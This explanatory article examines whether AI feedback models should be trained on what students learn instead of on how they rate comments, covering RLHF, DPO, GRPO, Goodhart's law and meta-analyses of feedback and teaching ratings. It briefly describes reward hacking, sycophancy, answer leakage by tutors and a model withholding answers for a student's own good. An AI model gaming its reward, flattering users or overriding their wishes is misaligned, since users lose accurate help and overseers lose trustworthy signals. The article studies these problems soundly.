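# Rewarding AI feedback for what people learn from it instead of how they rate it

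## Approval, performance and learning as targets for feedback

Feedback is information given to a person about their work, such as a teacher's note on an essay, a reviewer's comment on code or a cross beside a sum. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write feedback on essays, code, proofs and homework. Developers train these models partly on ratings, which are people's judgements of a response when they read it. A rating records whether someone liked a comment, but not whether their next essay was any better. The two may well differ, since education research finds that feedback improves performance on average but that more than a third of its measured effects are negative. Developers could in principle reward a model for what people learn from its feedback instead.

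### One wrong answer and three replies

A homework question illustrates the alternatives. A shop cuts the price of a £40 shirt by 20%, then cuts the new price by 10%. What does the shirt cost now? A student answers £28, but the right answer is £28.80. The first cut takes off £8, leaving £32, and the second takes off 10% of £32, which is £3.20. The student took both percentages from the original £40, which is the same as taking off 30%. The answer is only 80p off, but the student has misunderstood which amount a percentage applies to, and that misunderstanding will lead to mistakes in other questions.

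A model could reply in many ways. Here are three:

- Praise for the student: "So close! You've obviously got a good head for numbers. Keep it up!"
- The full solution: "Not quite. 20% of £40 is £8, which leaves £32. 10% of £32 is £3.20, and £32 − £3.20 = £28.80."
- A pointer: "You took the second 10% off £40. What was the price of the shirt just before the shop made that cut?"

Which of these a model learns to write depends on what its training rewards.

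### How ratings train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Here "feedback" means the ratings people give the model, not the feedback a model gives people on their homework.) Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train another model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The number that training increases is called the reward signal, and in RLHF it is a predicted rating.

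The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two comments with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A comment that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Since only the difference between scores matters, the scale has no fixed zero, and a comment can be preferred without being any good. Lambert similarly notes that the preferred answer in the data is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown.

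Two later methods appear repeatedly in research on tutoring. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO needs no separate reward model because it trains the language model directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting state to measure how much the preferred response has gained in likelihood relative to the rejected one, and training increases that gain. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on training, and one setting controls how far the model may drift from the copy.

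Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses a scorer but processes the scores differently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method to train a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model scored them. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores were. Training made answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If four comments on the shirt question score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training makes the last comment more likely and the first less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If all four scored 4, the question would contribute nothing to training.

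Neither method depends on where the preferences or scores come from. One comment could be preferred over another because it got a thumbs-up and the other did not, or because the student who read it passed a test the following week and the student who read the other failed. Test results are harder to get than ratings, though. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 training questions with 64 answers each, so a single pass through them means scoring more than nine million answers, but nobody can give one student 64 different comments on the same mistake and see which worked best.

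### Performance is not learning

Rewarding feedback for its results instead of its ratings requires choosing which results to measure. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of decades of psychological research, distinguishes performance from learning. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is a relatively permanent change in what someone knows or can do. It shows up as retention when people are tested later, or as transfer when they are tested on tasks that differ from the one they practised.

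The distinction between learning and performance began with experiments on rats. In one that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, rats went into a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and up to then those rats made as many errors as rats that never got any. After they found food, their errors dropped almost immediately to the level of rats that had found it every day. They had been learning the maze all along, but their behaviour hadn't shown it.

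Performance can also rise without much learning. People who practise one thing in a single block usually perform better during the session, while people who spread their practice out usually remember more. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a study commissioned by the British postal service, in which Baddeley and Longman varied how many hours a day postal workers spent learning to type postcodes. The workers whose practice was more spread out learned the keystrokes more effectively. In some experiments, the conditions that produce the most errors during practice also produce the most learning.

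The maze and keyboard experiments show that performance and learning can diverge, but these tasks are very different from responding to homework comments, and the experiments don't show how often feedback makes the two diverge. Another finding in the review is directly relevant to ratings. Learners tend to judge how much they are learning by how well they perform during practice, and can end up preferring conditions that teach them less. If so, approval partly follows performance, since a student who has just written down £28.80 has good reason to feel helped.

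### What each target might favour

For the shirt question, each target needs its own measurement. Approval is the rating the student gives the message when they read it. Performance is the student's second attempt at the question, with the message still on the screen. To measure learning, a teacher could wait a week and then ask the student, with no help available, for the price of a £60 coat after cuts of 25% and then 20%. The answer is £36, and the old mistake gives £33. A test of transfer might use a £50 ticket whose price rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, which leaves it at £49.50, not £50.

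The praise would probably score highest on approval, because it is pleasant to read. The full solution would probably score highest on performance, because anyone can copy £28.80 into a box. The pointer would probably score highest on learning, because it leaves the student to redo the step that went wrong, which is the step the coat question tests.

This is only a guess, and it could be wrong in several ways. A student who cannot work out 10% of £32 gets little from the pointer, and a beginner may learn more from one clear worked solution than from any number of questions. Praise might persuade someone to do ten more problems. A student in a hurry may rate the solution highest. Some students will like the pointer best, and for them the highest-rated message would also be the one that teaches the most.

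People can prefer one kind of feedback even when they learn equally well from another. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) compared fixed feedback from educators with feedback that an AI system generated on the spot, in an online experiment with crowdsourced participants. The two groups learned equally well, but participants rated the AI system's feedback higher for clarity, specificity, conciseness, motivation and overall satisfaction. Training on those ratings would push a model towards that style of feedback, even though the learning results gave no reason to prefer it.

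### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A thumbs-up is a proxy for being helped, and a correct second attempt is a proxy for understanding. The coat question is also a proxy, though a fairly good one, for a grasp of percentages that should last longer than a week.

Proxies cause little trouble when people only use them to measure, but problems start when someone tries to increase them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert describes the typical pattern in language models, in which the reward model's score climbs throughout training while the quality of the responses improves at first and then declines. The model has become better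 at earning the score, rather than merely memorising its training examples. For instance, it may write long, confident answers that raters like but that help nobody. Another familiar result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

Immediate ratings are flawed proxies because they rely on predictions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the value of advice usually depends on what happens after someone acts on it, which a person rating it immediately can only predict. The advice itself can change that prediction. A student who has just read that they are good with numbers may expect to do well in the test and rate the message more highly as a result.

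Measures of teaching can fail in the same way. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of research on tutoring with language models, that a tutor can improve whatever measure it is trained on without improving learning. Pressure for immediate success tends to produce answer leakage, where the tutor gives away a solution the student should have found. Rewarding a model when a student's second attempt at the shirt question is correct would encourage it to print £28.80 every time. Replacing approval with performance as the target might therefore make feedback worse.

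### How large the differences are

Researchers compare results from different tests using the effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose students who got the pointer average 54 marks on a later test, students who got the solution average 50, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *d* is 0.4. The division makes different tests only partly comparable, because *d* also depends on how much the students' scores vary. In a class of very similar students, with a standard deviation of 5, the same four-mark difference would give a *d* of 0.8.

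Many researchers judge effect sizes by benchmarks that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. An article from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that Cohen did not derive them from studies of education. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) argues that effects that look small on Cohen's scale are large compared with what most programmes achieve in the field. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) found that 36% of effects on standardised achievement in randomised trials were below 0.05.

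Small effects make it hard to use learning as a label. Suppose one student reads the better of two messages, another reads the worse, and both later take a test. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations means that the student who read the better message scores higher about 61% of the time. With an effect of 0.05, that falls to 51%, and the label is barely more informative than a coin toss. Averaging over students fixes this, but requires a great many of them.

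### Can learning be the reward, and should it be?

The case for replacing ratings turns partly on measurement: can anyone measure learning well enough to reward it? *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), a study of how a large online tutoring system should choose its help, shows what the compromise looks like in practice. The system's designers wanted to increase students' knowledge, which no website can observe. The researchers built a reward from the logs instead:

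reward = 0.4 × (correct on the second attempt) + 0.6 × (estimated ability)

The ability estimate comes from the student's first answers to every question in the lesson, so it is much harder to raise by giving away one solution. But both terms describe the same practice session, so the formula rewards performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. It may still track learning well, but only a later test could show that, and later tests are rare. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models and found ten that directly measured learning in people, only one of which tested transfer or delayed retention. (Many of the others had different aims, such as building a better simulated student.) They also describe a trade-off that no training method has removed. Scores for each message are easy to train on and easy to game, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but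 are noisy and, in practice, often come from simulated students.

Solving all of those problems would not settle whether learning should be the target at all. A person checking a till receipt wants the answer, £28.80, and has not asked for a lesson. A student with four more questions to do at eleven at night may also just want the answer, and a model that withholds it for the student's own good replaces the student's judgement with someone else's. Ratings have faults, but they come from the person the reply affects.

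## Meta-analyses of how feedback changes performance

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that people do better when someone tells them how they are doing. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from 1913, offered an explanation. It held that being told an answer is right acts as a reward and being told it is wrong acts as a punishment, and that both should improve the next attempt. R. B. Ammons supported the assumption in 1956 with a widely cited review of fifty years of research. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi found the case weaker than its reputation. Ammons had cited a mechanical device that let students check their multiple-choice answers immediately and usually improved learning, but he ignored its inventor's report that it made some learning worse, including the learning of Russian vocabulary. He had also treated the fact that people like receiving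 feedback as evidence that it improves their performance, which is much the same inference a developer makes when training a model on ratings of its comments.

### A third of the effects were negative

A meta-analysis pools the results of many earlier studies by converting them to a common scale, such as *d*, and averaging them. Two years before that article, the same pair published a meta-analysis on feedback, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996). According to *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007), a study qualified only if it included a control group, measured performance, had at least ten participants and did not mix the feedback with another treatment. The 131 qualifying studies, many of them from outside classrooms, had 12,652 participants. They yielded 607 effect sizes and 23,663 observations, since some participants contributed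 more than one observation.

On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of people who got none. But more than a third of the 607 effects were negative, meaning the group with feedback did worse than the group without it.

Each of those effects is a comparison between groups. Suppose 20 students get comments on their homework on percentages and 20 others get none. On the next exercise, the students with comments average 48 marks and the others average 50. If the standard deviation is 10, the effect is −0.2, and it counts as one of the negative ones. So the finding does not mean that a third of comments do harm, or that a third of people do worse after reading them. Some of the 20 students may have gained from their comments while others lost more, but nobody can tell which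 students gained, because none were in both groups. An effect of −0.01 also counts the same as one of −1, and a single unusual experiment can add several effects to the count.

Chance could explain only some of the negative results. If feedback always helped by exactly 0.41, a few studies would still find harm because the stronger students happened to be in the control group. The analysis had about 39 observations for each effect size, and with two groups of about 20 people, roughly 10% of the results would be negative by chance. Even if every study had only the minimum of ten participants, the figure would be about 26%, well short of the third that Kluger and DeNisi found. They also ruled out sampling error as the explanation, which leaves real differences between uses of feedback. Those differences must be large, because a bell curve centred on 0.41 has a third of its area below zero only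 if its standard deviation is about 0.95, more than twice the average effect.

Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that telling people they failed affects their performance differently, on average, from telling them they succeeded. This may be partly because people's reactions depend on why they are doing the task. Hattie and Timperley describe later experiments by Van-Dijk and Kluger in which positive feedback motivated people more than negative feedback when they wanted to do the task, but less when they had to do it.

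### Attention to the task and to the self

Kluger and DeNisi proposed an explanation called feedback intervention theory. The theory holds that people guide their behaviour by comparing how they are doing with a goal or standard and trying to close the gap. Because attention is limited, they act only on the gaps they are attending to. Feedback changes what they do next by shifting their attention.

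The theory arranges the things a person might attend to in a hierarchy. The details of the task are at the bottom, such as which price the second 10% comes off. Motivation for the task is in the middle, such as how hard to work on the remaining questions to get four out of five right. The self is at the top, such as whether they are any good at maths and what their teacher thinks of them. The theory predicts that feedback works less well as it moves attention up towards the self. A student wondering whether they are clever has less concentration left for the sum, and pride or embarrassment may also interfere.

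As an exception to this prediction, Kluger and DeNisi suggest that attention to the self may improve performance on simple tasks, much as an audience can speed people up at something they find easy. Attention to the self harms performance most on complex tasks, which need a person's full concentration.

To test the theory, they looked for moderators, features that go with larger or smaller effects. Hattie and Timperley reprint the main results from a somewhat smaller set of 470 effects. The average effect in this set was 0.38, and 32% of the effects were negative. The table gives the average *d* for each feature, with the number of effects in brackets.

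| Feature of the feedback or the task | Present | Absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
| Describes the change since earlier attempts | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Contains praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| Is discouraging by design | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
| Threatens self-esteem | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
| Comes with difficult goals | 0.51 (37) | 0.30 (373) |
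| Concerns a complex task | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |
| Comes often | 0.32 (97) | 0.39 (171) |

Hattie and Timperley mislabel the two numbers in the top row. Their labels suggest a comparison between telling people they were right and telling them they were wrong, but the original comparison was between feedback that included the correct solution and feedback that did not. A developer who relied on the wrong labels might train a model to tell people they are right more often.

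Praise and discouragement both have effects well below average. The law of effect doesn't easily explain why praise does so poorly, since praise should work as a reward. The attention theory predicts both results, because praise and discouragement make people think about themselves. A message about progress since the last attempt keeps them thinking about the task, and its average effect is among the largest in the table. This test of the theory is indirect, though, because it compares features of feedback that should draw attention to the self or the task, without observing anyone's attention. The theory's inventors also called it preliminary.

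The row on complex tasks shows an average effect close to zero, which is bad news for feedback on essays, code and proofs. Kluger and DeNisi remark that the people who probably need feedback most get the least from the usual kinds. They recommend tying feedback to a goal the person already has, since this keeps attention on the work. The computer row looks more encouraging, though the computers in those studies could do little more than mark answers and display stored text. Perhaps they did well because it is less embarrassing to have a sum marked wrong by a machine than by a teacher.

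In related research by Kluger, the further people's results rose above the standard, the more pleasant they found the feedback and the more they thought about things other than the task. If that holds for chatbot feedback, messages that distract people from their work could get high ratings.

### Task, process, self-regulation and self

Hattie and Timperley sort feedback by what the message is about. They distinguish four levels, which might look like this for the student who answered £28:

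- **Task:** whether the work is correct, and what is missing from it. "£28 isn't right. The answer is £28.80."
- **Process:** the method behind the work. "Each discount comes off the price just before it, so work out that price first."
- **Self-regulation:** how the student checks and directs their own work. "How could you test your answer before moving on?"
- **Self:** the student as a person. "You've got a good head for numbers."

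Hattie and Timperley argue that comments about the self are the least effective, and that comments about process and self-regulation help most with deep understanding. Comments about the task are useful when they lead to a better method, but they seldom do. One reason is that the benefit often doesn't carry over to other questions. In a 1998 study by Thompson, students improved only on the questions they had received feedback about.

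Task feedback can also be too specific. Simmons and Cope studied children using LOGO, a programming language in which they steer a "turtle" around a screen. The children did not learn to build up a rotation in steps when the feedback on each move was very specific. They used strategies that took in more of the problem when it was less immediate and specific. In an experiment by Kulhavy and colleagues, students read passages and answered multiple-choice questions. Those who then saw only the correct answer did better afterwards than those who also got explanations of why the other options were wrong. The researchers suspected that discussing the errors had made them easier to remember.

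The effect of feedback also depends on the student. Hattie and Timperley argue that feedback is most useful for correcting a misunderstanding, and that someone who lacks the basic knowledge needs teaching instead. People study a correction longest when they were sure of a wrong answer, and largely ignore it when they were guessing. A student who was certain of £28 might therefore learn a good deal from a comment that does nothing for a classmate who guessed the same number.

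The four levels come from a reading of many separate studies. No single experiment compared them, and Hattie and Timperley say only that process comments appear to work better than task comments for deeper learning. Both they and Kluger and DeNisi rank the self as the worst level for feedback, but Hattie and Timperley classify what a message is about, while Kluger and DeNisi classify what the reader attends to. The two can differ. For example, "£28 isn't right" is a comment about the task, but a student who has failed three maths tests this term may read it as a comment about themselves, which someone scoring only the text would not see.

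### Praise for the person and praise for the work

Wilkinson's 1981 meta-analysis found that teacher praise had an average effect of 0.12 on achievement. Hattie and Timperley think this average combines two kinds of praise. "You are a great student" gives a student nothing to use, while praise for effort or for applying a concept well at least points to something worth repeating, so they expect it to help more. They concede that earlier reviewers did not always separate the two. The effect of 0.09 in the table above is for praise about the task, so avoiding praise of the person is not enough to make praise effective.

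Experiments provide better evidence than averages because they vary the praise and hold other things constant. Mueller and Dweck ran six experiments with primary-school children. Children praised for ability became more concerned with performing well than with learning. After a failure, they enjoyed the tasks less and reported doing worse. Meyer and colleagues found that when a teacher praised older students for a success and stayed neutral about a failure, the students concluded that the teacher thought they had little ability. Younger children took the praise at face value.

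In a 1988 experiment, Ruth Butler compared written comments, marks, praise, and comments combined with marks. Only comments on their own led to learning gains. Adding a mark cancelled the benefit, which suggests that starting a correction with a compliment may also do harm.

Students nonetheless like praise. In Sharp's survey of adolescents, 26% preferred loud, public praise for achievement on a task, 64% preferred quiet, private praise, and 10% wanted the teacher to say nothing. Other research found that younger pupils would rather be praised for trying hard than for being clever. Ratings from such pupils might steer a model towards praising effort instead of ability, but they would still steer it towards praise.

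### Information, rewards and punishments

Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of feedback at 0.79, almost twice Kluger and DeNisi's figure. They averaged the results of twelve meta-analyses. That method counts a study twice if two of the meta-analyses include it, and it gives a small meta-analysis the same weight as a large one. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, went back to the original studies instead. They searched 32 meta-analyses for usable data on education and found 994 effects from 435 studies, with more than 61,000 people in total.

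The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. The most extreme value came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward, which reported an effect of almost 12 standard deviations for an experiment with groups of 20 people. Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how its author had calculated that number, and she did not reply when they asked.

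Even without the extreme values, 83% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies, with chance accounting for the rest. The kind of feedback explained some of it:

- **Rewards and punishments** had an average effect of 0.24, from 39 effects.
- **Corrective feedback**, which tells students whether they were right and what the answer was, averaged 0.46, from 238 effects.
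- **High-information feedback**, which adds help with how to do the task and how to monitor one's own work, averaged 0.99, from 42 effects.

The effect of high-information feedback is 0.75 larger than that of rewards, a gap about three times the effect of rewards itself. This fits older findings on rewards such as stickers and prizes, which contain almost no information about the task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found in a 1999 meta-analysis that they reduced people's own interest in tasks that were initially interesting. In the data of Wisniewski and colleagues, 21% of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the feedback behind those effects was uninformative rewards or punishments.

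There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. The researchers classified feedback from the studies' abstracts, and could do so for only about a third of the effects. Results also varied widely within each category, so "high-information" feedback is not a single treatment with one reliable effect. Experiments with a control group had an average effect of 0.42, while studies that only tested students before and after feedback averaged 0.63, because students tend to improve between two tests anyway. This difference is too small to explain the whole gap between kinds of feedback, but it may help explain why only 17% of the effects were negative, while Kluger and DeNisi, who required a control group, found that more than a third were.

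The average is probably also inflated because researchers seem to have published fewer of the studies in which feedback failed. Journal articles had an average effect of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for dissertations. Small studies with weak results were scarcer than expected among the journal articles, but not among the dissertations.

More recent work on feedback from computers points in a similar direction. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.41 for 116 uses of digital feedback. Even marking answers only as right or wrong was better than giving no feedback, and the focus of the feedback was one of the features associated with larger effects. *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German research summary for teachers from Clearing House Unterricht, lists the results of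 a 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues on learning with technology. Measured in Hedges' *g* (*d* with a correction for small samples), telling students whether they were right had an effect of 0.23, giving the correct solution 0.36, and explaining it 0.69. Feedback on how students plan and check their own thinking had an effect of 0.52, less than explanation alone. Each average comes from between 7 and 14 studies, so the order could easily change, but it gives little support to the idea that each further layer of information adds more benefit.

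### Immediate and delayed feedback

A chatbot can reply in seconds, whereas a teacher may take days. Older research conflicts on whether that speed helps. A 1988 meta-analysis by Kulik and Kulik, as Hattie and Timperley report it, found that some delay was better after tests and immediate feedback was better during classroom work. In an experiment by Clariana and colleagues, delay made almost no difference for easy questions (effect size −0.06) but had a very large benefit for hard ones (1.17). Clearing House Unterricht also lists a larger effect for delayed feedback (0.56, from only seven studies) than for immediate feedback (0.41, from 38 studies).

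*ManyClasses 1* (2021) tested whether the timing of feedback affects learning by running the same experiment in 38 university classes. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback on assignments either immediately or a few days later, then compared their marks on later class assessments. Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021) reports that the study included just over 2,000 students, in 17 disciplines at five universities. The overall difference was 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The researchers had also named in advance 40 features of classes and students that might change the result, and found no credible effect for any of them. Delayed feedback may have had a modest advantage in some kinds of class, but the sample included too few of those classes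 to tell.

*ManyClasses 1* shows how unreliable a comparison between different studies can be. The studies of delayed feedback that Cai and colleagues pooled may have differed from the others in the subjects taught, the students or the tests, and any of these could produce a difference of 0.15. In *ManyClasses 1*, students in the same class took the same assessments, and the difference disappeared. Both groups got feedback, so the experiment doesn't test whether feedback works.

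### Feedback written by AI

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students. Students who got feedback from AI performed slightly better than students who got it from people (*g* = 0.25), but the 95% interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the true average could be anything from a small disadvantage to a considerable advantage. Because the comparison is with human feedback, an effect near zero would mean that the AI did about as well as people.

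*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of several kinds of automated writing feedback. The effects of feedback from ChatGPT were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The meta-analysis also found that little of what students learned from automated feedback in general transferred to new writing tasks. A student may follow the suggestions and submit a much better second draft, then write the next essay about as well as before.

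Larger claims for AI in education have not held up well. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 earlier meta-analyses, covering many uses of AI besides feedback, and found severe publication bias. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect to 0.196, about a third of its uncorrected size, with a credible interval that started at zero. Results also varied enormously between studies. Publication bias makes reported gains such as 0.6 from an AI tutor look more typical than they are.

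### From averages to a model's comments

Comments that explain something about the work tend to go with better results than comments that only reward or praise. Kluger and DeNisi, Wisniewski and colleagues, and the technology studies all found some version of this pattern, though their findings are not fully independent, since Wisniewski and colleagues reused some of Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 data. The pattern is plausible enough to guide a first attempt at training, and a developer could write it into the criteria for scoring a comment.

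It is harder to say how much such criteria would achieve, because most of these effects come from comparing feedback with no feedback, while training a model means choosing between two comments on the same piece of work. High-information feedback had an average effect of 0.99 and corrective feedback 0.46, but a student who gets an explanation would not necessarily gain 0.53 more than they would have from the answer alone. Different researchers tested the two kinds on different students, with different tasks and tests. People who design elaborate feedback may also put more effort into the lessons around it. A study that randomly assigned similar students to one kind or the other could separate the effect of the feedback from these other differences, as Butler's did for marks and comments.

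Many of the outcomes also measure performance, not learning. Kluger and DeNisi set learning aside and wrote mainly about motivation. Wisniewski and colleagues grouped school achievement, memory and test scores together as cognitive outcomes. The average of 0.43 for feedback that gives the correct solution may therefore partly reflect people using an answer they had just read.

Goodhart's law applies to such criteria too. A model rewarded for information content could keep adding explanations, checks and strategies long after a student had stopped reading, and Kulhavy's students did better with less information. Kluger and DeNisi advised practitioners to test whether their feedback works before relying on it. A company with millions of users can test this better than any teacher, because it can randomly assign two versions of a comment and compare how the students who read them do on their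 next piece of work.

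## Studies that measure both what learners like and what they learn

A company that randomly assigned two versions of a comment could also collect ratings and check whether the version that taught readers more was also rated higher. Most published comparisons of ratings with test results cover something larger, such as a lecture, a university course or a few sessions with an AI tutor. They are still useful because the better teaching got higher ratings in some of them and lower ratings in others.

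### Physics students who felt they had learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In week 12 of each course, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups, in separate rooms, for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium (the forces on objects that stay still), one group had a lecture and the other had active teaching. In the second, on fluids, the groups swapped methods, so every student experienced both.

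Both classes used the same slides and handout of problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor went round asking questions and helping, and then they saw the same solution. The main difference was whether students struggled with a problem before seeing the solution. The pointer and the full solution to the shirt question differ in a similar way, although the active students did eventually get the solution.

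After each class, students rated four statements, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test, written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, but their ratings were 0.56 standard deviations lower. They rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes taught as lectures. The test came straight after the class, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later.

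Deslauriers and colleagues call the link between feeling and learning a strong negative correlation. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. Their description fits the averages, because the method with the higher ratings had the lower scores. For individual students the link could be much weaker. Half the observations came from each method, so the gap between the methods contributes only 0.25 × (−0.56) × 0.46, or about −0.06, to the correlation between a student's rating and that student's score. One student's opinion is therefore weak evidence about which class taught more, but the average of 149 opinions clearly favors the class that taught less. A reward model predicts what people typically prefer, so it behaves more like the average.

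Students with better midterm marks scored higher on the test but felt they had learned less. If a developer pooled ratings from all students and compared them with test scores, some of the correlation would reflect differences between the students rather than differences in how they were taught.

### Effort and fluency

Robert Bjork, who co-wrote the review of learning and performance discussed earlier, coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve long-term learning, such as spacing out practice sessions. Trying to solve a problem before seeing the solution can have the same effect.

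The physics students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. Of the 17 interviewed, 15 called the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, 14 described frustration and confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively, which they mostly took to mean clearly and smoothly, also felt they had learned more. Once Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for how effective students thought the instructor was, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned.

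Smooth delivery can raise ratings without changing learning. Carpenter and colleagues showed students a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Students who watched the fluent lecturer expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount. Language models write fluently even when their advice is bad, so ratings of AI comments may be especially prone to this problem.

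However, making a message harder to read does not reliably improve it. Some experiments suggest that people think more carefully about material they find harder to process, but *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, notes that other researchers dispute this. The physics students benefited from the work of solving the problem, which is more useful than the effort of reading a badly written hint.

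Students may rate classes that take effort more fairly once they know about this bias. In a later physics course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk on why active classes can feel less effective than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their view of active teaching had improved, and 75% said the talk had helped. However, the course had no comparison group without the talk, and nobody tested whether students had become better at judging how much they learned.

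### Classes where students preferred the active version

Students do not always prefer the easier option. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, the opposite of the physics result. The researchers suggest that students with a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues likewise found that feelings of learning tracked test scores more closely among students who already knew more physics. But at the medical school, students with better academic records did not differ from their classmates in this respect, so expertise may not be the explanation.

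Students can also rate active teaching more highly when it makes no difference to their results. *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions* describes a course that randomly assigned students to lectures or to a "flipped" class, in which students usually study the material beforehand and work on problems together in class. The two groups did equally well in exams, but the flipped group gave the course higher ratings and thought they had learned more. The lecture group believed they were getting a worse education and lower marks, even though all students could compare their marks with the class average at any time.

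*Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) reports a small study of statistics workshops. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own class's data ended up with more knowledge and confidence than students who analysed ready-made data, but they were no more satisfied. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, too few to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

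These results make it hard to name a single correlation between approval and learning. Students may dislike a method because it is hard work, or like it because it seems modern, and neither reaction depends on how much they learn.

### Ratings of university teachers

Universities have collected ratings of teaching for decades, so far more evidence exists about teachers than about AI comments. The best studies use large courses divided into sections, which are separate classes with different teachers but the same syllabus and final exam. If students learn more from the teachers they rate highly, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam marks. In 1981, Peter Cohen pooled 68 studies of this kind and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings of the instructor and achievement. He concluded that students "do a pretty good job" of telling teachers apart by how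 much they have learned, and universities have cited his work in defence of ratings since.

In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) re-examined the original studies and found that the correlation came largely from the smallest ones. Cohen had given every study equal weight, even though some covered only five sections. With five sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so if journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be those with very high correlations. Several reported correlations above 0.9, which Uttl and colleagues consider impossibly high. Among Cohen's studies with at least 30 sections, the correlation was 0.27.

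Uttl and colleagues then searched for studies themselves and found 97. The average correlation was 0.23 before they corrected for the bias towards small studies, and they concluded that ratings and learning had no significant correlation. The six largest studies covered between 63 and 190 sections each. Their correlations were 0.04, −0.26, −0.09, 0.21, 0.29 and −0.25, which average −0.01. An earlier meta-analysis, Clayson's *Student Evaluations Of Teaching* (2009), also found that the correlation shrank, from 0.33 to 0.13, when larger studies counted for more. Uttl and colleagues don't trust the second figure, because Clayson had entered Cohen's entire meta-analysis as if it were one study with 35 sections.

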